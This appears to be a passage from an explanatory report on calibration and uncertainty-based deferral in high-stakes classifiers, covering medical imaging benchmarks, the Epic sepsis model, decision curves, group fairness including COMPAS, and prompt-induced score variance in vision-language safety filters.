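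The benchmark compares twelve methods, all based on the same ResNet-50 design. Six are single networks: an ordinary one, one that uses dropout at test time, and four other Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for some or all of its weights instead of single values, so repeated predictions for the same image can differ. The other six are ensembles, each made of three networks of the same kind. The researchers ranked the images by the entropy of the averaged prediction, referred the most uncertain ones to an imagined expert, and measured performance on the rest.

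Under the severity shift, accuracy rose steadily as the networks referred more images. Once the dropout network had referred about half the images, it made no mistakes on the rest. The ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve this, and some of the other Bayesian networks did worse than the ordinary one. However, every image in this test shows disease, so a model that confidently called everything diseased would get a perfect score.

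The results under the country shift were much less reassuring. The table shows error rates, converted from the published accuracies, among the images retained when none, half or 70% are referred. Mean-field networks are Bayesian neural networks that treat the uncertainty in each weight as independent.

| Method | EyePACS: 0, 50%, 70% referred | APTOS: 0, 50%, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.4%, 4.1%, 3.5% | 13.8%, 12.4%, 14.6% |
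| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 9.7%, 2.8%, 2.1% | 12.5%, 7.6%, 9.9% |
| Dropout ensemble | 8.4%, 2.2%, 1.6% | 12.4%, 12.0%, 12.3% |
| Mean-field network | 14.3%, 5.5%, 4.1% | 15.9%, 7.9%, 7.3% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 12.2%, 4.6%, 3.3% | 13.0%, 6.3%, 6.0% |

On the Indian images, the ordinary network's error rate on retained images was about the same with 70% of cases referred (14.6%) as with none referred (13.8%). The difference is within the variation between training runs. For six of the twelve methods, the error rate on retained images rose when referral increased from 50% to 70%, though only very slightly for the dropout ensemble.

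The error over the whole dataset still falls as more images are referred, but it would also fall with random referral. With half the images referred, the ordinary network would leave 62 mistakes per thousand Indian patients, compared with 69 with random referral. On the US images, the figures are about 20 and 57. The expert would do as much work in India as in the US, but would catch few more mistakes than by checking random images.

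Results on the familiar EyePACS images didn't predict which method would do best on APTOS. The dropout ensemble had the lowest error on EyePACS at every referral rate in the table, but referral barely helped it on APTOS. The mean-field ensemble looked unremarkable on EyePACS but had the lowest retained error of all twelve methods on APTOS at both referral rates.

The usual measure of discrimination, the AUC, did not reveal any harm from the change in data. The ordinary network's AUC, the chance that it gives a diseased image a higher risk than a healthy one, rose from 87.4% on the US images (EyePACS) to 92.2% on the Indian ones (APTOS). Nearly all the methods met the British health service's standard for sensitivity and specificity on the Indian images, while only the dropout methods met it on the US ones. Label shift alone would leave the AUC unchanged, so the images must also have differed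 in some relevant way.

Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referral under the country shift was no better than random. The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion, since every method had a lower error rate with half the images referred than with none. Their conclusion rests largely on the AUC among retained images, which for the ordinary network fell to 55.4% at 70% referral. The network could have such a low AUC and still be 85% accurate if most of the retained images were healthy and it confidently missed much of the remaining disease. A clinic should worry about those missed cases even if the overall error rate looks tolerable.

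### Thyroid scans and a threshold set in advance

RETINA fixed the share of cases to refer. Working systems more often fix a threshold, as Sadib, Mukit and colleagues did in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (July 2026). They trained five networks to recognise malignant nodules in TN5000, a set of 5,000 ultrasound images, and recalibrated each on held-out images. They then applied the system, unchanged, to 614 images from another collection, TN3K.

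The system first measures how much the five networks disagree and sends images with high disagreement to a radiologist. For the remaining images, it recommends a biopsy if the predicted probability of malignancy is high, suggests no biopsy if the probability is low, and sends the image to the radiologist if the probability is intermediate. The researchers chose the thresholds on TN5000 so that at least 95% of biopsy recommendations would be for malignant nodules and at least 98% of "no biopsy" suggestions would be for benign ones.

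Calibration was much worse on the new images, with ECE rising from 0.014 to 0.190, far more than chance could explain. Part of the cause may be that 71% of nodules in TN5000 were malignant, compared with 38% in TN3K. If nothing else had changed, a predicted risk of 80% would correspond to an actual risk of about 50% in TN3K, by Bayes' rule. But the AUC also fell, from 0.94 to 0.79, so the difference in class frequency can't be the whole explanation. The two collections also came from different sources, and the researchers cropped the nodules differently.

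The deferral rate changed as much as the calibration. A disagreement threshold meant to pass half of the images passed only 20.5% of those in TN3K. With the check for intermediate probabilities also applied, 83.7% of the TN3K images went to a radiologist. The researchers also tried four other sets of thresholds from TN5000, designed to pass larger shares of images at the disagreement check.

| Intended share with low disagreement | Sent to a radiologist, TN3K | Biopsy recommendations | Of these, malignant |
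|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.7% | 94 | 76.6% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 178 | 65.2% |
| 80% | 63.0% | 221 | 62.4% |
| 90% | 74.3% | 152 | 77.0% |
| 95% | 73.9% | 154 | 77.3% |

On TN5000, the policy in the 80% row had sent only 31% of images to a radiologist. A department that planned its staffing around that figure would have received twice the expected work. None of the policies came near the intended 95% for biopsy recommendations. The workload doesn't fall steadily down the table, because each policy also has its own probability thresholds.

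The thresholds were unstable even without a shift in the data. The researchers chose them on only 400 images at a time, and in five repetitions on TN5000 the share sent to a radiologist ranged from 23% to 39%. Some of the difference on TN3K could therefore come from chance in setting the thresholds, although 63% is far outside that range.

Sadib and colleagues report the area under the risk-coverage curve only for TN5000, but their published counts give some idea of what happened to the ranking on TN3K. With a cut-off at 0.5, the ensemble was right on 66.8% of the images. Its "benign" answers were right 84% of the time and its "malignant" answers 55%. The 80% policy deferred almost two thirds of the images, withholding nearly all of the "benign" answers and keeping many of the "malignant" ones. As a result, only 144 of its 227 automated suggestions (63%) agreed with the diagnosis, a slightly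 lower share than without deferral.

The strict rule for ruling out cancer was partly responsible for this. Among the "malignant" answers, the policy kept the better ones, raising the share that were correct from 55% to 62%. So the ranking still contained some information, although it had become much less reliable. On TN3K, none of the six "no biopsy" suggestions was for a malignant nodule, but six are too few to establish that the rule was safe.

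RETINA and the thyroid study show that calibration, discrimination and error ranking can fail separately. On the Indian retina images, disease discrimination improved while error ranking got much worse. On the thyroid images, calibration and discrimination both failed, but the ranking remained partly useful. Since two-class temperature scaling can't improve a ranking, a clinic that recalibrates after the data change still has to check whether the cases the model is likely to get wrong reach the reviewer.

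### Does distance from the training data help?

One possible remedy is to defer inputs that look unlike the training data. A common method measures how far an image's features in the network are from those of training images. In November 2026, *ShiftGuard* tested a simple version on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class.

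| Uncertainty score | Failure AUROC | Mistakes among the 5,000 most certain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance combined | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding distance to a score that combined confidence and entropy made the ranking worse, by much more than chance variation in the test images would explain. It also lowered the ECE slightly, from 0.026 to 0.019, but that difference is too small to mean much.

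*ShiftGuard* used only familiar, undistorted photographs and one trained network, so it doesn't settle whether distance helps under shift, where distance would be most likely to be useful. Broader evidence also favours confidence. It did best overall when Jaeger and colleagues compared scores across many kinds of shift, and it was the best at finding mistakes in the weather task of the *Shifts* benchmark.

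### What can be done without new labels

Unlabelled cases from the new population show whether the inputs or the scores have changed. A clinic can track the mean confidence and the share of cases above its deferral threshold. A sudden change in either is worth investigating, but a steady deferral rate does not rule out a problem. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of their handwritten-digit classifiers gave very confident answers to images of letters, so a fixed threshold could defer fewer cases than planned even though nearly every answer is wrong.

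The clinic can keep its workload constant by resetting the threshold using recent scores. If it has staff to check 20% of cases, it sets the threshold at the score that 20% of recent cases exceed. This controls the number of cases deferred but not the number of mistakes among the rest, as the results on the Indian retina images showed.

Under a covariate shift, weighting can correct a calibration curve without new labels. The analyst weights each old case by how common its kind is in the new population relative to the old one. In this section's first example, the two groups each made up half of the old patients and make up 10% and 90% of the new ones, so their weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The weighted frequency of disease is (0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.7)/2 = 0.72, which matches the frequency at the new hospital.

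According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), weighting the old data works only if the relation between inputs and labels is stable and the old data include every kind of case found in the new. If the old hospital treated no children, weighting its records can't provide information about children. The weights are also hard to estimate for images, and the paper warns against concluding that the labels have changed just because one attempt at weighting fails.

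Label shift requires a different calculation. Suppose a classifier flagged 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in the original data, and it now flags 24% of all patients. If the cases within each class look the same as before, the share who are ill is now (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. The clinic can then adjust the probabilities with the same Bayes' rule correction that undoes class weighting. This would have only partly corrected the probabilities for the thyroid scans, because the fall in AUC shows that the images within each class had changed too.

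### What a small labelled sample adds

Only labels from the new population can reveal a concept shift or test whether one of these corrections has worked. If a model is right on two thirds of cases, a random sample of 200 labelled cases gives its accuracy with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an overconfidence of 15 points would be obvious. The same sample can also be used to fit a recalibration map with one or two parameters. Platt scaling is often safer than temperature scaling after a change in class frequency or after class weighting.

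Checking the error ranking takes more labels when mistakes are rare. If a third of the answers are wrong, 200 cases contain about 67 mistakes, and a failure AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. If 5% are wrong, 200 cases contain only ten mistakes, and the standard error rises to about 0.09. The sample must also include cases that the model would have kept, because a clinic that learns the true answers only for deferred cases cannot detect the model's confident mistakes.

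Choosing a deferral threshold to limit the error rate also requires labels. *ShiftGuard* demonstrates one procedure. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted cases and the errors among them in a labelled sample, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. Of the thresholds whose limit is below the target, it picks the one that accepts the most cases. The limits hold simultaneously for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, with 95% confidence.

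With a target of 5%, the size of the labelled sample greatly affected the share of test images the system could accept.

| Uncertainty score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance combined | none | 68% | 81% |
| Distance | none | none | 62% |

With 1,000 labels, the upper limit on the error rate among images accepted by the entropy threshold was 4.0%, and 2.05% of the accepted test images were wrong. This guarantee depends on the labelled sample and the future cases coming from the same population. If the population changes, the clinic would have to repeat the procedure with new labels. A model that makes more mistakes after the change would probably have to defer more cases to meet the same target.

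## What harm does poor calibration do in high-stakes classification?

Poor calibration does harm when it changes a decision. A doctor who treats every patient whose predicted risk is above some threshold needs the probabilities to be accurate near that threshold, but can tolerate large errors elsewhere. The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### From error costs to a threshold

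Suppose a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and count a false alarm as 1. If a patient's true risk is p, leaving the patient untreated has an expected cost of 9p, and treatment has an expected cost of 1 − p. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

9p > 1 − p

which means p > 0.1. The general formula for a cost-based threshold gives the same result, 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

If a model gives a group of patients a risk of 5% when 15% of them are ill, the doctor leaves them untreated, at an expected loss of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 per patient. Treating them all would have reduced the loss to 0.85. Over 1,000 such patients, the difference is as bad as 500 extra false alarms. The error doesn't change accuracy at a 50% cut-off, because 5% and 15% both count as "healthy", and it adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

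An error of the same size can be harmless far from the treatment threshold. If the model predicts a 60% risk where the true frequency is 70%, the doctor treats the patient either way. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a model calibrated only at the threshold can still support the best decisions, provided that patients with predicted risks above the threshold have an event rate above it and those with predicted risks below the threshold have an event rate below it. This has to hold for each predicted risk separately. Suppose some patients have a predicted risk of 12% and a true risk of 5%, and others have a predicted and true risk of 50%. Their combined event rate can be well above a 10% threshold, but the first group shouldn't be treated.

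Few models are used at only one threshold, though. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a drug that lowers each patient's risk of a heart attack, p, by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The benefit of 0.1p outweighs the harm of 0.01 when p is above 10%. A drug twice as effective would lower the threshold to 5%, and a model calibrated only around 10% might no longer be safe to use.

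Proper scores cover all thresholds at once. At a threshold c, charge c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. A patient who turns out to be ill is missed at every threshold above the predicted risk p, so the charges add up to

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

For a healthy patient the costs add up to p²/2. Both totals are half the squared error, so the Brier score is an average of costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It gives thresholds around 90% the same weight as those around 10%, even if no doctor would wait for a 90% risk before acting. Flores and colleagues use Schervish's general version of this result to build a modified log loss that averages costs only over the range of class frequencies a clinic might plausibly meet.

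### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually measure the value of a model's decisions by net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. With n patients and a threshold t, *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives it as

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into the same unit as cases found. At a threshold t of 10%, it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one case found. For a given set of patients and a given threshold, the strategy with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected loss.

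Vickers and colleagues use the example of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer. A hypothetical second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. For every 100 men, it leads to four useful biopsies and nine unnecessary ones. The net benefit of each strategy is as follows:

| Threshold | Biopsy men flagged by the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
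|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these values against the threshold. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk does best to have one without the second test. At a 10% threshold, the test has the same value as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Using the paper's hypothetical statistical model, which has an AUC of 0.79, is the best strategy at all but the lowest thresholds. At 10%, it is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers.

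Dividing all of that model's predictions by ten would leave its AUC at 0.79, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. With a threshold of 10%, no one would have a biopsy and the net benefit would fall to zero.

Something similar happened with a real model. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes how Nam and colleagues compared two models for the same biopsy decision. One had the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so neither AUC nor calibration alone was enough to choose between them. According to Vickers and colleagues, Nam's team found that a model did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

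A calibrated model can't have a lower net benefit than treating everyone or no one. *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* proves this for moderate calibration, in which every predicted risk matches its observed frequency. Treating a patient whose true risk is p adds p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) to the total net benefit, which is positive exactly when p is above the treatment threshold t. A calibrated model therefore selects the groups that add to the net benefit and leaves out those that subtract from it. A miscalibrated model can still have a higher net benefit than a calibrated one if it separates patients much better.

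Vickers and colleagues warn against using a decision curve to choose the best threshold. Doctors first have to agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harms of each kind of mistake, and can then check whether using the model is the best strategy across that range.

### Twice as many men on the list

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) compare two British models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation study of 2 million patients, QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206, so a health service that chose by AUC would have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

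The same paper describes harm that involves no threshold. A model that overestimates the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation gives couples false hope. One that underestimates a couple's chance of conceiving without treatment could lead the woman to accept unnecessary risks.

Some of the causes of poor calibration Van Calster and colleagues list are specific to medicine. University hospitals may treat more patients with a given disease than regional ones. Medical practice also changes. For example, European clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at a time, so success rates no longer matched those a model had learned. Measurements can also differ systematically between hospitals, for example because laboratories use different assay kits.

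### A malnutrition model in daily use

The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use a model called MUST-Plus to decide which patients a dietitian should assess for malnutrition. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) compared the model's predictions with the dietitians' formal assessments. They recalibrated the model on 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022 and tested the result on 17,278 patients from 2023.

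MUST-Plus ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, but its predicted risks were much too high. The calibration intercept was −1.17, and the average distance between the predicted risk and the smoothed calibration curve was 19 percentage points. Logistic recalibration, the same method as Platt scaling, reduced that distance to one point.

However, recalibration also cut the share of malnourished patients the model detected, from 75% to 35%. About 23% of the test patients were malnourished, so the published rates imply roughly the following numbers per 1,000 patients.

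| | Malnourished and flagged | Malnourished and missed | Flagged unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 174 | 58 | 200 |
| After recalibration | 81 | 151 | 54 |

The recalibrated model missed 93 more malnourished patients and avoided 146 unnecessary referrals. Its decisions were therefore worse if missing a patient does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. We would expect this result if the threshold stayed the same while the predicted risks fell. The old threshold may have been too high, with the inflated risks partly making up for it. Liou and colleagues expect a lower threshold to restore sensitivity. Since logistic recalibration keeps patients in the same order, a suitable threshold would reproduce the old referrals exactly. A hospital that recalibrates a model in use has to reset the threshold at the same time. Calibrated risks make this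 easier because the hospital can calculate the threshold directly from the relative harm of the two kinds of error.

The study measured the model's errors but not what happened to the patients afterwards, so it can't show how much harm the missed patients suffered.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, far below the figure Epic had reported.

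*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the usual alert threshold caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of alerts were correct. If 70 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis, staff would receive about 190 alerts, about 23 of them correct, and the model would miss 47 cases.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A model can be well calibrated for one definition of a disease and badly calibrated for another.

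Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They cite several studies that found poor discrimination and calibration in the first version. The second version was better on every measure, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but the score at which it detected 60% of sepsis cases varied widely.

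| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0 to 100) that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of encounters without sepsis flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

These differences show that a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. The differences don't prove miscalibration, because even a calibrated model can need different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity in different populations.

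The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so its measured performance also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 per hospitalisation but 0.62 per prediction. At a threshold of 25, 14.5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so a doctor who read the score as a percentage would overestimate the risk. When each prediction was counted separately, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

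### How often researchers check calibration

Recent reviews suggest that many researchers still don't measure calibration, though practice varies a lot between fields. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) covers 91 studies, only a minority of which evaluated calibration. Failing to do so was the most common methodological problem the review found. *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Prognosis Prediction* (2026), a review of oral cancer models, found almost no calibration measures or decision curves.

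Other fields report calibration more often. Calibration plots appeared in 7 of 15 studies in *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children* (2026), and in 11 of 21 in *Predictive models for post-ERCP pancreatitis* (2026), which concerns a complication of an endoscopic procedure. They appeared in 18 of 24 in *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults* (2026). All the models in the last two reviews had a reported AUC.

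Even researchers who report calibration may not have tested it well. Many use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk and gives a p-value for the mismatch between predicted and observed events. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it, because the p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error and the test often fails to detect miscalibration. In some studies covered by the review of catheter complications, researchers nonetheless treated a p-value above 0.05 as enough to call a model acceptable.

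The gap matters more when models are otherwise hard to tell apart. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of deep vein thrombosis, found that models with similar AUCs can differ substantially in calibration. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) review risk models for heart surgery in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*. In one comparison with more than 220,000 patients, machine learning raised the AUC from about 0.82 to 0.83 over an established score but didn't improve calibration. Bašković and Pogorelić (2026), in *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, found the same emphasis on discrimination in models for childhood appendicitis, with calibration often missing. Neither review is presented as exhaustive.

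### Missed cancers among the retained cases

A retention curve can improve while the most harmful mistakes remain. Suppose a classifier makes 30 mistakes on 1,000 images, 20 false alarms and 10 missed cancers, and a clinic can check the 200 images with the highest uncertainty scores. With one uncertainty score, those 200 include all 20 false alarms but none of the missed cancers. With another, they include all 10 missed cancers but only five false alarms. After the clinic corrects the mistakes it finds, the error over the whole dataset is 1.0% with the first score and 1.5% with the second, so the first has the better curve at this point. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed cancer as nine, the remaining harm is 90 units with the first score and 15 with the second.

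Confidence can be a poor guide to which cases to check first. With a 50% cut-off, a classifier labels an image with an 8% chance of cancer "benign" with a confidence of 0.92, so the image is among the last to be checked. But if the clinic acts above 10%, this is one of the hardest cases to decide. That threshold implies that missing a cancer costs nine times as much as acting on a benign image. If the clinic takes the action with the lower expected cost, its expected cost for a case with probability p is the smaller of 9p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0.1. To reduce cost, the clinic should check the cases with the highest expected cost first.

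| Probability of cancer | Confidence with a 50% cut-off | Expected cost of the cheaper action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

This order depends on calibration. If the model gives the first case a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.05, its expected cost appears to be 0.27, so it drops below the third case. Recalibrating the probability of cancer can change which cases a cost-based rule sends to the reviewer. If a check costs half as much as a false alarm, and the reviewer is always right, the clinic should check every case with a probability between about 0.056 and 0.5.

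*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* compares a single network with an average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. The ensemble looks much better on its risk-coverage curve.

| | Single network | Ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Share retained before the first mistake | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 | 11 |
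| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |

If the clinic keeps every prediction and a missed abnormal cell is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the ensemble's mistakes do as much harm as 137 false alarms and the single network's as much as 111. The ensemble does less harm only when a miss is less than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. But a clinic that checked the least certain 28% of images would catch all 14 of the ensemble's missed cells, so the harm depends on how many images the clinic checks. The ensemble missed four more cells than the single network, a difference that could be due to chance.

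The cost of mistakes also depends on how many cells are abnormal. About three quarters of these cells were abnormal, but most cells in a screening programme are normal. If only one cell in 100 were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, the ensemble's mistakes would cost about 47 per 1,000 cells and the single network's about 87, because nearly all the mistakes would be false alarms.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measured the harmful mistakes directly. They used a Bayesian network to grade diabetic retinopathy, the disease in the RETINA benchmark, and counted the two most severe of four grades as critical because patients with these grades need treatment. Their main measure is the share of retained critical cases that the network classifies as safe.

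They sampled 30 sets of weights, so each image received 30 predictions. Mutual information measures how far these predictions disagree overall, but not which grades they disagree about. Toure and Stephens split it into an approximate contribution from each class k:

C_k = (variance of the probability of class k) / (2 × its mean)

Dividing by the mean matters because the variance of a rare class is always small. If a grade has an average probability of 0.06, its variance can't exceed 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056, however much the predictions disagree. The table gives results for four of the ten scores they tested. The area is the average share missed over all retention fractions, so lower is better.

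| Uncertainty score | Critical cases missed, 80% of images kept | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 43.9% | 0.639 |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 0.604 |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 0.436 |
| Largest C_k of the critical grades | 30.2% | 0.285 |

Confidence was the worst of the ten scores at 80% retention, although it has often been the best at finding mistakes of any kind. Even with the best score, three in ten of the retained critical cases went undetected. This measure ignores false alarms, so it can't show which score leads to the least harm overall.

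The ranking of the scores changed when the researchers used dropout to produce the 30 predictions. The area for the largest C_k rose to 0.419, about the same as for mutual information (0.425). Another of their scores, which is meant to identify images where probability moves back and forth between safe and critical grades, had an area of 0.416 with the Bayesian network but 0.197 with dropout. A clinic would have to test these scores on its own network before choosing one.

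### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but give the wrong risk for both men and women. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk for every patient in a group with equal numbers of men and women. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women are ill, the two errors cancel. But if doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold between 20% and 30%, they will treat all the women, even though the women's actual risk is below that threshold.

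The Mount Sinai model overestimated risk for both sexes, but more for women, with a calibration intercept of −1.49 compared with −0.88 for men. The average distance from the calibration curve was 24 percentage points for women and 15 for men. Calibration differed significantly between Black and White patients but AUC didn't, so checking discrimination alone would have missed the problem. Recalibration reduced the difference in intercept between the sexes from 0.61 to 0.11. Liou and colleagues presumably fitted a separate recalibration map for each group, since a shared one would hardly have closed that gap. The share of malnourished women that the model detected fell to 27%, another sign that the threshold needed to change too.

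A fair classifier might be expected to be calibrated within each group and to make each kind of error equally often in every group. These two requirements generally conflict when the groups have different event rates. Here is an invented classifier that gives everyone a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
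| People with the event | 500 | 350 |
| Given 0.8 (of these, with the event) | 500 (400) | 250 (200) |
| Given 0.2 (of these, with the event) | 500 (100) | 750 (150) |
| Flagged, among people without the event | 20% | 8% |
| Missed, among people with the event | 20% | 43% |

A prediction of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups, yet people who will not have the event are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

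The conflict has a short proof if we compare average predictions instead of error rates at one threshold. In a group with event rate b, let y be the average prediction for people who have the event and x the average for those who don't. In a calibrated group, the overall average prediction equals the event rate, so

b = b·y + (1 − b)·x, and therefore b/(1 − b) = x/(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in two groups, the event rates must be the same too, unless the classifier is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1), which makes the fraction on the right undefined. Flores and colleagues note that this incompatibility has made calibration contentious as a measure of fairness. The incompatibility also led researchers to develop multicalibration, which requires calibration in many subgroups at once. Multicalibration gives more people accurate risk estimates but doesn't remove the conflict.

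The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had been rated medium or high risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had been rated low risk. ProPublica argued that the score was biased because its mistakes exposed Black defendants to harsher treatment and favoured White ones.

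Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended. On this view, a judge needs a score that means the same thing for everyone. The error rates differ because the rates of recorded reoffending differ, at about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

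Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same data. The argument that a single threshold minimises the total harm from errors favours Northpointe, since a single threshold treats two people with the same risk alike. Equal error rates would require different thresholds for the two groups or less accurate scores. But Northpointe's side of the argument is only about total harm, while ProPublica's objection is about who bears it, including defendants who wouldn't have reoffended and gain nothing from the score being calibrated.

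Calibration within groups is also too weak to establish fairness by itself. A score that gave every defendant the average rate for their race would be calibrated in each group but ignore everything else about the individual. The records are also a problem for both sides, because they show who was caught, not who offended. If police watch one group more closely, a score can match the records and still overstate that group's risk.

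### When the wording of a prompt moves the score

Online platforms face a similar choice between errors when they filter content. A low threshold blocks harmless posts, and a high one lets harmful posts through. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) studies filters built from vision-language models, which take images and text as input. These filters prompt a model to answer "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe and use the probability of "U" as the score.

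The researchers wrote 15 prompts that worded the same task differently and tried them on seven models and two benchmarks. The standard deviation of an input's score across the prompts averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An input with an average score of 0.5 could easily get 0.3 with one prompt and 0.7 with another. The scores were also overconfident. For a typical prompt, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, and log loss was worse than from always predicting 0.5 on all 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

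Averaging the 15 scores required no labels and gave a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations. With labels from one benchmark, UnsafeBench, the researchers could also choose and recalibrate a single prompt, or recalibrate the average. The table shows the mean log loss over the seven models.

| | UnsafeBench (new cases) | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 prompts | 0.624 | 0.743 |
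| Best prompt, recalibrated | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts, recalibrated | 0.566 | 0.651 |

On the second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, always predicting the share of unsafe cases in the UnsafeBench training data scored 0.685, so the recalibrated single prompt was hardly better than a prediction that ignores the input.

Choosing a prompt by log loss also gave poor results for two models. The chosen prompts ranked unsafe inputs below safe ones more often than not, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.37 on the training data. They had the lowest log loss because their mistakes were less confident, not because they made fewer.

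Weng and colleagues then set thresholds on the UnsafeBench training data so that the filters would block at most 5% of safe inputs. With those thresholds, the uncalibrated filters blocked 5% to 6% of safe inputs on new UnsafeBench cases, but 16% to 17% on HoliSafe-Bench. Recalibration didn't help on HoliSafe-Bench, where the recalibrated single prompt blocked 19.5% and the recalibrated average blocked 17.4%. A platform that used the recalibrated average and expected to block 50 of every 1,000 harmless posts would have blocked 174, even though that method had the best probabilities of the three on that benchmark.
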